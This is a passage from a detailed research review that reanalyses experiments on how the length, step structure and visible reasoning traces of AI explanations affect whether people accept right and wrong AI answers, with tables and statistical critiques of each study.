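One group saw only a spinner and the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation, another saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs, each with a different reason for the same decision. The researchers condensed these texts from Gemini's own reasoning, which was too long to read in a reasonable time. In the printed example, the one-paragraph text is about 60 words long and the three-paragraph text about 175. The groups had 250, 250 and 252 members.

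| | No reasoning | One reason | Three reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, personality rating hidden | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, personality rating shown | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from seeing the personality rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

When participants had the personality rating, which the AI lacked, one reason raised agreement by 4.0 points. Two more reasons raised it by another 0.4, which is well within chance. Before participants had the rating, agreement was already so high that it had little room to rise, and the pattern was less clear. One reason raised it by 1.3 points (p = 0.053) and three reasons by 2.0 (p = 0.005), but the difference between one and three was again not significant.

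Each group made about 5,000 decisions with the personality rating in view. Even if all those decisions were independent, the difference in agreement between one reason and three would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The experiment could therefore have missed a further rise of one or two points, but it would almost certainly have detected another rise of four.

Chen and colleagues describe the extra agreement as over-trust, but agreement alone can't establish that. Suppose the AI advises against a candidate with little education and moderate experience. A participant who follows the AI is probably right if the candidate's personality rating is 1 and probably wrong if it is 5, but both decisions count equally towards agreement. The agreement figures also include decisions where participants had already reached the AI's answer on their own.

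The accuracy figures help to fill this gap. When there are only two options, following a right recommendation raises both agreement and accuracy, while following a wrong one raises agreement and lowers accuracy. The change in the share of decisions that follow a wrong recommendation is therefore

(change in agreement − change in accuracy) / 2,

as long as the AI is equally accurate throughout. Without reasoning, the personality rating lowered agreement by 11.5 points and raised accuracy by 18.2, so the share of decisions that followed a wrong recommendation fell by about 14.9 points. With one reason the share fell by only 12.5 points, and with three reasons by 12.0. The share of decisions that followed a right recommendation rose by between 3 and 4 points in all three groups. If the AI happened to be more accurate for one set of 20 candidates than for the other, all the groups' figures would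 shift by the same amount, and the comparison between them would still hold.

So the reasoning did seem to make people keep following wrong recommendations that they could have overruled, by about 2.5 points out of every 100 decisions. Lengthening it from one reason to three made almost no difference here either. (This calculation reads the reported gains in accuracy as percentage points, which is how the agreement figures work.)

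The three-reason text also took longer to appear. The researchers displayed the reasoning word by word, at 20 words per second, so the printed examples would have taken about three seconds for one reason and nine for three. They showed the no-reasoning group a spinner for as long as the one-reason group waited. Participants in the three-reason group saw more text and watched the AI appear to deliberate for longer, but they were hardly more likely to agree with it.

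The hiring task was artificial, with a formula for the right decision, whereas readers can partly check most real explanations against their own knowledge of the world. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts could be harder to persuade because they have more confidence in their own judgment, or easier to persuade because the jargon of their field might impress them.

### A plateau in route choices

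Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, tested a much wider range of lengths. They asked people to choose a route, and an AI recommended one, with an explanation in Japanese. In their first experiment, people accepted the recommendation more often with an explanation than without one, but 100 and 300 characters had about the same effect. A second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted the recommendation more often with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance didn't differ significantly between 100, 300 and 1,000.

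The researchers conclude that there is a threshold at about 100 characters, which they equate to roughly 50 English words. Their results fit a more gradual curve equally well. They report that 300 and 1,000 characters did better than 50, but they don't report that 100 did. Acceptance may therefore have kept rising slowly between 50 and 300 characters, with each step too small to detect. The experiments show fairly clearly that a tenfold increase from 100 characters to 1,000 (about 50 to 500 English words) changed people's decisions very little.

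Explanation length did not affect how much people said they trusted the AI, even though the 50-character explanations were less effective. This is another case where trust ratings did not match what people did.

People can reasonably prefer a slower but prettier route, so the route experiments had no wrong answers for anyone to accept. A longer explanation might also work differently when it contains an error, since every extra sentence gives the reader another chance to notice something wrong. The experiments could not detect such a difference.

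### A middle length at which people caught more errors

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people catch errors in explanations of different lengths. The study showed 24 professionals from fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare 15 questions each from a modified version of the Watson–Glaser test, a widely used test of critical thinking. Each question came with a ChatGPT response containing a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Participants judged whether each response was correct. Eight were right and seven were wrong.

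After collecting the responses, the researchers sorted them by word count into short, medium and long thirds. They used a statistical model to estimate how often people judged the responses correctly. The brackets in the table contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Response | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses that people rejected | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
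| Right responses that people accepted | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

People accepted about 76% of the wrong responses when they were short, 46% when they were medium-length and 69% when they were long. They accepted right responses at similar rates across the three lengths. On these figures, people could tell right from wrong reasonably well at medium length (d′ about 1.0) but poorly with long responses (0.3). They could not do so with short responses (−0.1), accepting wrong ones slightly more often than right ones.

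Friedman and colleagues had predicted this result because an earlier study of AI-assisted note-taking found that a moderate amount of help led to the best test scores. That makes their explanation more credible than one found afterwards, but there are still several reasons to doubt that medium length was what helped.

The main problem is that each question had only one response. The long, medium and short responses answered different questions, so a difference between lengths could equally be a difference between questions. Each third contained five of the fifteen responses, and only seven responses were wrong in total, so each third had two or three wrong ones on average. A single obvious mistake could have produced the peak. For example, if people normally rejected a wrong response 30% of the time but rejected one with an obvious mistake 80% of the time, a group containing one of each would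 average 55%. The researchers' statistical model does allow some questions to be easier than others, but no model can reliably separate the effect of length from the effect of the question with only two or three questions at each length.

The lengths also didn't differ by much. The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70, so at least half of them were between 42 and 70 words long, including all of the short ones and some of the medium ones. Some short responses were probably only a few words shorter than some medium ones. It is hard to see why a difference that small would double the rate at which people spot mistakes.

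The confidence intervals are also wide. Judging by their widths, medium responses beat short ones by about 2.3 standard errors and beat long ones by about 1.8, so even the researchers' own estimates give only weak evidence that people do worse when responses get longer than medium. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the model doesn't account for the same 24 people making all the judgments, some of whom may have been more sceptical than others.

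The researchers also made the errors in a particular way, by taking correct reasoning and changing only the conclusion. In one question, participants had to say whether a statement about free speech in modern democracies assumes that free speech hasn't always been important to democracy. ChatGPT pointed out that the statement doesn't mention history and correctly concluded that it doesn't make this assumption. To plant an error, the researchers would have kept an analysis like this one and put the opposite conclusion at the end. Some participants noticed such changes, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end".

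Participants could therefore catch an error by noticing that the conclusion did not follow from the reasoning, much as people in Kim and colleagues' experiment rejected more explanations that contradicted themselves. When a chatbot makes a mistake by itself, its reasoning usually leads to the wrong answer, so a reader has to find the flaw in the reasoning. A result about spotting a last-minute switch may not apply to that task. This type of error could even have put long responses at a disadvantage, since, as Kim and colleagues point out, a contradiction may go unnoticed in a long, complex response.

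Friedman and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They note that longer responses took more time to read, so fatigue or wandering attention might explain part of the result. They recommend that future studies set the length at, for example, 50, 100 and 150 words while keeping the information the same. They describe medium length as a potential "sweet spot" but conclude that length alone does not reliably improve people's judgments.

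### Which pattern fits the evidence

Length has also varied in studies that were about something else. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants judged 64.5% of answers to be correct when they saw the model's whole reasoning trace, and 58.5% when they saw a summary of it. These figures and the reported rates of false trust imply that participants accepted about 54% of wrong answers with the trace and 51% with the summary, a gap of less than half its standard error. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, found that answers tailored to the user's context were 21 words longer. Answer length did not predict how much people were persuaded (p = 0.38), but the study could not separate the effects of length and tailoring because they changed together.

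The four experiments that compare lengths more directly are:

| Study | Lengths compared | Measure | Result as explanations got longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | 9 words, 24–34 words, 64–115 words (medians) | Probability that people gave to the answer being right | Rose at both steps, with no gain in telling right from wrong |
| Chen and colleagues | None, about 60 words, about 175 words (from one printed example) | Agreement with the AI's recommendation | Rose 4.0 points with one reason and 0.4 more with three |
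| Maehigashi and Yamada | None, and 50 to 1,000 Japanese characters (about 25 to 500 English words) | Acceptance of a recommended route | Rose at first, then level from 100 characters or a little above |
| Friedman and colleagues | 42–150 words, in thirds | Acceptance of right and wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted: 76%, then 46%, then 69% |

These results don't fit well with agreement rising steadily as explanations get longer. In the hiring experiment, about 60 words of reasoning raised agreement by 4 points. If every word had the same effect, the roughly 115 extra words in the longer text would have raised it by about 8 more points, but they raised it by only 0.4. The route experiments found no significant change over a much wider range of lengths.

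A jump in persuasion when the first reasons are added fits better, although the rise may be more gradual. Steyvers and colleagues found that confidence was still rising between their short explanations and their long ones, but the short ones had only 24 to 34 words. The shortest explanations in the route experiments were about the same length and also persuaded people less than longer ones did. The briefest reasoning in the hiring experiment was already twice as long, which may explain the apparent conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' result. All three results are consistent with persuasion rising quickly over the first 50 to 100 words and then levelling off. Where it levels off is a guess, because the experiments used different tasks, languages and measures, and confidence may well keep rising after decisions have stopped changing.

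Only Friedman and colleagues found evidence for a middle length at which people accept the fewest wrong answers. Their short and long responses led to similar rates of acceptance, as we would expect if the effect of length had levelled off by 42 words. Only the medium group differed, and its result depends on two or three questions. A larger experiment could still find such a length. The other three experiments could not have found one, because they didn't count accepted wrong answers separately at each length.

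All four experiments changed the content of the explanations along with their length. The longer texts in the hiring experiment gave more reasons, and those in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues sometimes gave better ones. None of the researchers compared an explanation with a wordier version that made the same points, so the levelling-off might occur because the added reasons repeat the first one's message, because readers skim after the first few lines, or both.

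The hiring experiment is the most useful guide for a company thinking of shortening its explanations, because it measured decisions and included a group that was shown no reasoning. When people knew something the AI didn't, cutting the reasons from three to one lowered their agreement with the AI by less than half a point, while removing the last reason lowered it by four points.

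## Does the number or arrangement of steps matter, apart from length?

The longer explanations in these experiments usually had more steps as well as more words. A step here is one separate claim or inference. Sixty words can hold three steps or eight, and eight might look more thorough. No published experiment appears to have changed the number of steps, their numbering or their layout at a fixed word count and then counted how many wrong answers people accepted. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that presented solutions in different formats or planted flaws in individual steps.

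### Why step count is hard to isolate

A model that writes more steps normally writes more words too. Each new step also adds a claim, often with a word like "probably" or "clearly", and another place where a reader could notice a mistake. If people accept more wrong answers, any of these changes could be the cause. The hiring experiment had this problem because its longer text also gave more reasons.

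Researchers also disagree about what counts as one step. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, describe simple rules that start a new step at every sentence or every blank line. How a model divides its text depends heavily on the examples it learned from, so a "step" can be much longer in one model's output than in another's. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that most work divides steps at blank lines. It considers having a strong LLM mark the steps instead, but the boundaries can change between runs, and the model may alter the text.

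Keeping the word count fixed solves only part of the problem, as an invented example shows. A shop raises the price of a £50 coat by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The coat now costs £48, because the cut is 20% of £60, which is £12. An assistant wrongly answers £50 and could defend that answer in either of these ways, each 34 words long:

| Step | Three-step version | Eight-step version |
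|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop first raises the price of the coat by 20%. | The coat starts at £50. |
| 2 | It then cuts the price of the coat by 20% too. | The rise is 20%. |
| 3 | The rise and the cut cancel out, leaving the price at £50. | That adds £10. |
| 4 | | The price becomes £60. |
| 5 | | The cut is 20%. |
| 6 | | That removes £10. |
| 7 | | £60 minus £10 is £50. |
| 8 | | So the price has not changed. |

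The three-step version would test whether people accept a false rule, that equal percentages cancel out, when the text contains no figures that would expose it. The eight-step version would test whether they accept the same mistake when the working is shown and they can find the error by calculating 20% of £60. If more people accepted the eight-step version, it would likely be because it looks more careful. If fewer did, the extra figures probably helped them check.

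The two versions still differ in more than the number of steps. The eight-step version has shorter sentences and more numbers, and its mistake is a wrong sum instead of a wrong rule. A researcher could test layout alone by printing the same eight-step text as a numbered list and as a paragraph. Comparing the two arguments as plain paragraphs would show the effect of the extra claims without the numbering. The experiment would also need right answers in each form, to separate discrimination from acceptance bias.

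A study of whether the number or arrangement of steps matters would need roughly 1,600 independent judgments of wrong answers for each version of the explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in acceptance. This assumes that about half of people accept a wrong answer. The judgments should also cover many different questions.

### The same problem in six formats

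Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, came closest to testing arrangement. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats:

- a direct answer;
- ordinary step-by-step reasoning;
- several separate solutions with a majority vote;
- a plan followed by its execution;
- a series of smaller subproblems;
- a general template applied to the problem.

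The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, and planted one error in some of the explanations. Each of 50 university students looked for errors in all six versions of one problem.

| Format | Flawed explanations flagged | Correct explanations flagged | Faulty step found, of those who picked a step | Students who found the format most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
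| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 3 |
| Step by step | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 11 |
| Several solutions and a vote | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 13 |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 7 |

(The other five students had no preference. "Flagged" includes answering "I cannot determine".)

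Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer reasoning that is planned or split into subproblems, but are better at checking plain step-by-step reasoning. The figures only partly support this. Students flagged 92% to 96% of flawed explanations in every format, so the format made almost no difference to whether they noticed a problem. They raised fewer false alarms on step-by-step reasoning (8%) than on plans (19%) or subproblems (21%), but each rate comes from about 25 judgments, and the gaps are only about 1.3 standard errors.

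The clearest difference was in finding the faulty step. Of the students who picked out a step, 95% chose the right one in step-by-step reasoning and 57% in plans, a gap of more than three standard errors. With subproblems, 90% chose the right one, so extra structure did not always make the faulty step much harder to find.

The planted errors may also have differed between formats. Of the 21 students who found the faulty step in step-by-step reasoning, 10 then correctly named the kind of error, but none of the 12 who found it in a plan did. Errors in the plans may have been harder to identify. In the factual problems, the researchers planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats. They also acknowledge that the formats differed in length, wording and detail.

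These students caught far more errors than people in most of the other experiments, partly because the researchers asked them directly to look for errors. Another reason is probably that each student saw the same problem six times, with some versions correct and some flawed. Anyone who had just read that the answer was 42 would be suspicious of a version that arrived at 45. The students judged the reasoning but never said whether they would accept the answer, so the experiment does not measure overreliance.

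*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested two displays of the same reasoning. Students judged 80.6% of explanations correctly when the steps appeared one at a time and 73.5% when they read plain text. The step-by-step display also added colours and a summary of the problem, which may explain some of the difference.

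### A missing step is the hardest flaw to see

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues tested which faults people notice in a chain of steps. They took 400 scenarios from a collection of moral dilemmas, each with a picture, a short description and a label that says whether the behaviour is acceptable. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote step-by-step reasoning for a verdict on each scenario. The researchers paired each scenario with a right verdict, which matched the label, and a wrong one.

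The researchers checked that the reasoning was sound, then put a flaw in most of the explanations. They deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on, reversed the meaning of such a sentence so that it contradicted the rest, or added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported.

Each of 800 online workers saw one explanation and its verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments. They flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the missing steps. They also flagged 15.5% of the explanations that had no planted flaw. Sensitivity (d′), which accounts for these false alarms, is about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.7 for missing steps.

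Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text itself, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what the argument needs and see that it isn't there. Removing a step also made the explanation slightly shorter, yet people agreed with the verdict nearly as much as when the reasoning was complete (4.00 against 4.21).

The three-step version of the coat example leaves out the £60 and the £10, the figures that would expose the mistake. If people are as bad at noticing gaps in arithmetic as in moral reasoning, cutting steps from a wrong explanation could make them less likely to challenge it. That is a guess, because Park and colleagues inserted the gaps themselves and used only moral judgments.

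Some of the missing steps may not have been errors. People leave obvious points out of everyday arguments, and listeners fill them in. Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have thought a deleted sentence too obvious to mention. Someone who fills the gap correctly and reports no error has arguably read the explanation well, so the 39% probably understates how many people would notice a gap that mattered.

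Six AI models that can read images had the same difficulty when Park and colleagues gave them the explanations, catching 30–68% of the missing steps and 70–94% of the contradictions. An AI judge caught 31% of missing steps when the researchers asked only whether there was an error, and 79% when they described the three kinds of flaw, with false alarms at 20% both times. Telling it to look for a missing premise raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%. The researchers did not try these prompts on people, who might also find more gaps if they knew to look for them.

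Missing steps also seem to be common in real explanations, though it is unclear how common. Park and colleagues report omissions in roughly 56–68% of the reasoning they collected from the six models. But they also report that only 23% of explanations from one of them, GPT-5.2, contained any error. The larger figures may be shares of the errors rather than of the explanations.

### What people did with the flaws they noticed

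Noticing a flaw in the reasoning and rejecting a wrong answer did not always go together in this experiment. The table shows right and wrong verdicts separately.

| Reasoning | Flagged, right verdict | Flagged, wrong verdict | Agreement, right verdict | Agreement, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
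| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

When the verdict was wrong, 27% of people reported an error in reasoning that had none, compared with 4% when it was right. Park and colleagues suggest that some people took their disagreement with the verdict as evidence of a mistake in the reasoning. This inflates the detection rates for wrong verdicts. Missing steps therefore seem even harder to notice when the verdict is wrong, because their 48% detection rate is not far above 27% (d′ about 0.6).

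People mostly rejected the wrong verdicts whatever the reasoning was like, probably because most had a firm view of each scenario before they read the AI's reasoning. Visible flaws mainly lowered agreement when the AI was right. A contradiction, for example, lowered agreement with a right verdict by 1.24 points and with a wrong verdict by only 0.09. The experiment is weak evidence about overreliance because the situations were easy to judge and it used average ratings instead of counting how often people accepted a verdict.

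Across all the flawed explanations, people who missed the flaw agreed with the verdict more (4.08) than people who noticed it (3.30). Missing the flaw might have led them to agree, or agreeing with the verdict might have made them less inclined to look for a flaw. Park and colleagues also counted how often someone missed a flaw and rated agreement or trust at 5 or more. For explanations with missing steps, their main text reports 27.5%, but an appendix reports 42% when the verdict was right and 35% when it was wrong, and no average of those two figures can be 27.5%. Either way, the rate is well above the 9% to 14.5% for contradictions and invented details.

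Park and colleagues also varied how certain the reasoning sounded by swapping words such as "might" and "clearly" while keeping the length almost the same. People flagged an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Agreement hardly changed (3.70, 3.85 and 3.78). The researchers conclude that a confident tone discourages scrutiny, especially of missing steps.

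The tone figures seem to include the explanations without planted flaws, since the three flagging rates average 46%, whereas people flagged about 58% of the flawed explanations. A confident tone may therefore have made people less likely to report an error, whether or not the explanation contained one, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed. Either way, an experiment on step count would need to control for tone as well as length, because each added step can change how confident the explanation sounds.

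### Do people use the steps they ask for?

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, asked 68 people what kind of reasoning they found helpful. Each participant saw answers to six factual questions. One group saw the reasoning immediately, another saw it after a short delay, and a third could open it with a button. The researchers also varied whether the reasoning was correct, and whether it ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither.

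The timing made no significant difference. People accepted 89% of answers with immediate reasoning, 95% with delayed reasoning and 88% with the button. With about 23 people in each group, the differences have a standard error of about four points, so the study could have missed a modest effect of timing.

People accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% with incorrect reasoning, but the answers appear to have been right in both cases. In the published example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast. The incorrect reasoning puts Miami in California, then notes that it lies on the Atlantic and reaches the same conclusion. The study therefore does not measure how often people accept wrong answers. The same limit applies to its results on sentences expressing certainty. Acceptance was 91% with no such sentence, 96% when the AI sounded sure and 84% when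 it sounded unsure.

In their comments, participants asked for reasoning in separate steps that they could check one at a time. One liked seeing the AI's working because it let them "see where the bad information was coming from". Sun and colleagues recommend designing explanations this way, but they didn't vary the number or size of the steps, so their experiment can't show whether separate steps would help people catch more mistakes.

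Students in Lim and colleagues' experiment were good at finding the faulty step in step-by-step reasoning, which supports asking for it. But on a separate problem, where the explanations seem to have been correct, they said they would rely on step-by-step reasoning more than on a direct answer (4.04 against 3.32 out of 5). They were also less inclined to verify it before a real decision, averaging 2.44 with step-by-step reasoning and 1.84 with a direct answer on a scale from 1 ("definitely verify") to 5 ("would not verify").

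These are stated intentions, and relying more on correct reasoning is not a mistake. Still, people who ask for steps so they can check them may check less once they have them. Kim and colleagues saw something similar with sources, which most of their participants never opened. Separate steps would also do little to help people catch a missing step, the flaw they miss most often, because someone who checks every step shown still has to notice that one is missing.

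## Do the visible reasoning traces of current models have the same effect?

Most of the explanations in these experiments were short texts that a model wrote to justify an answer. Many products also show users some version of a model's reasoning trace. Models produce traces because this improves their answers, and Chen and colleagues point out that nobody designed the traces to persuade. A trace might therefore sway readers less than an argument for the answer would, or it might sway them more because it looks like a record of how the model worked the answer out.

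Two experiments have compared raw traces and summaries with an answer alone. In one, people who read the traces accepted more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones. In the other, people who read the traces solved fewer problems, but they also used a different model and a different interface from everyone else.

### What users of reasoning models see

Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek's R1 show users the raw trace, while the leading American companies seem to show a summary. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, note that GPT-5 provides only a summary of its reasoning, and that ChatGPT typically puts it in a drop-down box. Many users may never open it.

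Researchers don't always agree about what a model's visible reasoning contains. Fernandes and colleagues used one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models because it exposes its complete traces. Palod and colleagues describe the text these models show as a commentary that differs from the real trace, and they suspect the models may write it afterwards to explain the answer. If researchers disagree, ordinary users are unlikely to know whether they are reading a raw trace, a summary or an explanation written afterwards.

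Some visible "thinking" consists of statements of intention rather than reasoning. *Watching AI Think* (2026) notes that commercial chatbots increasingly show such statements, for example an aim to be supportive and non-judgemental. In its experiment, people who sought help from a chatbot found it more trustworthy and competent when the visible thinking emphasised expertise. When there was no visible thinking, they thought it had made little effort. The experiment did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers.

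### How a trace differs from an argument for the answer

Palod and colleagues print all four kinds of text for one of their exam problems, a four-option calculus question that the AI answered correctly. The raw trace from R1 runs to several hundred words and reads like rough notes. It starts with a half-remembered shortcut and a derivation of it. A few lines later, the text reads "But wait: Is that property always valid?", and the derivation starts again and reaches the same result. The rest of the calculation follows line by line. Near the end, the trace mentions that a direct computation could confirm the answer but doesn't include one. The last lines are about how to format the output.

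A different model, GPT-4o mini, summarized this trace in two short paragraphs. The summary leaves out all of the doubts and most of the working, and replaces the main calculation with a phrase about "performing the necessary calculations". It also adds a mistake. The trace correctly describes the limits of the integral as symmetric, but the summary describes the whole expression inside the integral as symmetric, which is false. A reader of the summary would see a false statement next to a right answer, with almost no working to check. Leaving out working could also hide a mistake, since Park and colleagues found that missing steps are the flaw people notice least.

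DeepSeek's V3 model wrote the post-hoc explanations. For the one-sided version, the researchers gave it the problem and R1's answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. The printed example is a series of equations with no hesitation. For the two-sided version, they asked V3 for reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect, in up to 250 words each. R1's answer in the example is right, and the reasons against it are all hypothetical, such as that someone might forget to halve a result or get a sign wrong, though R1 had done neither.

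Hesitation in a trace could lower readers' confidence by showing them where the model might have gone wrong. But in this trace, reassurance follows every doubt, which could make readers think the model checked its answer carefully.

### Traces on problems that readers couldn't solve

Palod and colleagues asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to very hard exam problems, half of which the AI had got wrong. The table shows how often each group accepted the answers. The last two columns are calculated from these rates.

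| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | False trust | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
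| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

(The paper's tables differ slightly. Working out the wrong-answer acceptance rates from its figures for accuracy and recall, which is another name for H, gives 53%, 55%, 52%, 58% and 47%.)

People accepted almost exactly the same share of wrong answers with the raw trace as with no explanation, but they accepted more right answers (75.0% against 60.4%). This is the clearest difference between the two conditions, at about 2.2 standard errors if all the judgments are independent. The trace seems to have made people more willing to accept answers and somewhat better at telling right from wrong, although the gain in d′ is only about 1.6 standard errors.

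This experiment is too small to show that traces are harmless. The difference in F between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points, so the data are compatible with traces raising or lowering acceptance of wrong answers by up to about 14 points. That range easily includes the increase of roughly 7 points that Kim and colleagues found for ordinary explanations. Also, about half of each group's judgments of wrong answers were about the same two problems, which everyone saw. If R1 wrote an unusually convincing or unconvincing trace for one of them, that alone could move the result by several points.

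Palod and colleagues interpret their results differently, concluding that traces and post-hoc explanations persuade without informing, and that people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. This fits the one-sided explanation, where both acceptance rates rose, but the trace raised only the acceptance of right answers. They also write that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the bare answer, but in their table false trust was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw only the answer.

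In a footnote, they suggest that people who saw only the answer didn't know enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is probably true, since that group's d′ was close to zero. But if so, the people who saw a trace got some useful information from it.

The study used an AI that was wrong half the time, which also affects which text looks best. If the AI were right 90% of the time, and people still accepted its right answers and its wrong answers at the rates seen in the study, they would judge 72% of its answers correctly with a trace, 66% with a two-sided explanation and 59% with no explanation. The trace would then be the best of the three, unless accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

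### Arguments for and against the answer

The two-sided explanation is the only text in this experiment that noticeably moved both rates in the desired direction. Compared with the bare answer, it led people to accept 7.3 points fewer wrong answers and 7.3 points more right ones. Each change is only about one standard error. Together they raise d′ by about 1.5 standard errors, slightly less than the raw trace does. People judged about 60% of answers correctly with either text, although Palod and colleagues call the two-sided explanation the only one that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

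The researchers also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. In this model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided explanation as with the two-sided one (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70, p = 0.017). That interval is surprisingly narrow, because roughly 200 judgments should give one from about 1.0 to 3.0 even if they were all independent, and allowing for differences between people should widen it further. The evidence is therefore probably weaker than the p-value suggests. A simpler measure of the same difference in the paper has an interval that includes zero, as does the simpler measure of the gain in accuracy over the bare answer, which runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 17.0.

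The two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 points compared with the one-sided explanation, but it also lowered acceptance of right answers by 6.3 points, much as in Si and colleagues' experiment. Arguments against an answer seem to make people more cautious in general, but it is less certain that they help people tell which answers are wrong.

Such arguments might help for at least two reasons. People might weigh the objections and find them stronger when the answer is wrong. Or the heading alone ("This answer may be incorrect because") might remind people that the AI makes mistakes. The hypothetical objections in the printed example would be little help to someone weighing the arguments, but they would work as a reminder. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing some people only a warning that the answer may be wrong.

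### Whether people could follow the trace

After each judgment, Palod and colleagues asked whether the text had helped participants understand how the AI reached its answer. People found 83% of one-sided explanations helpful, compared with 72% of two-sided ones, 64% of summaries and 57% of raw traces. Raw traces were rated lowest even though they are the only texts of the four that the model produced on the way to its answer. The other texts are shorter and tidier. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) also reports that people rated summaries and post-hoc explanations of R1's traces as easier to understand than the traces themselves.

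The paper breaks acceptance, accuracy and false trust down by whether people found the text helpful, and this is enough to work out how many wrong answers they accepted in each case. Suppose that people accept a share A of the answers, and that a share T of those are wrong. The share of all the answers that are both wrong and accepted is then AT. The total share of wrong answers, w, follows from the accuracy:

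w = accuracy − A + 2AT

When people found the reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 84% of the wrong answers. I calculated this rate from three figures. People accepted 86.7% of all answers, 43.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong, and they correctly judged whether an answer was right 55.8% of the time, which implies that 45% of all answers were wrong.

| Text | Wrong answers accepted, text helpful | Wrong answers accepted, text not helpful | Right answers accepted, text helpful | Right answers accepted, text not helpful |
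|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 84% | 22% | 89% | 53% |
| Summary of the trace | 71% | 18% | 83% | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 60% | 50% | 79% | 50% |
| Two-sided explanation | 45% | 50% | 73% | 52% |

The average acceptance rate of 54% for wrong answers with a trace therefore combines two very different rates. When people felt that a trace had helped them understand, they accepted nearly all answers, right or wrong. When they didn't, they rejected most wrong answers and nearly half of the right ones. The same split appeared with summaries, but with post-hoc explanations it was small for wrong answers.

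People may have judged an answer by whether they could follow the trace. This would have helped them slightly, because 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones, although that difference could be due to chance. If people did judge answers this way, a model with easier-to-read traces could lead them to accept more wrong answers, because they would find more of its traces helpful.

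But participants rated how helpful the trace was after they had judged the answer, and those who had just decided it was correct may have been more willing to say that the trace had helped. The experiment can't show whether the judgment influenced the rating or the reverse, because the researchers didn't vary how easy the traces were to follow.

### What a flaw in a trace says about the answer

Checking a trace only helps if flaws in the trace tend to go with wrong answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested this with small models trained on artificial school mathematics problems, where a program can verify every line of the working. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the models' correct answers came with an invalid trace. Models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems never produced a valid trace, but still answered 82% of problems correctly when the problems were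 like those in training.

A trace that contains a real mistake may therefore still come with a right answer. The models in that study were about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and developers do not deliberately scramble their training data, so the 31.6% may not apply to large commercial models. The study does show that a model's traces and answers can be only loosely related even when it was trained only on valid traces.

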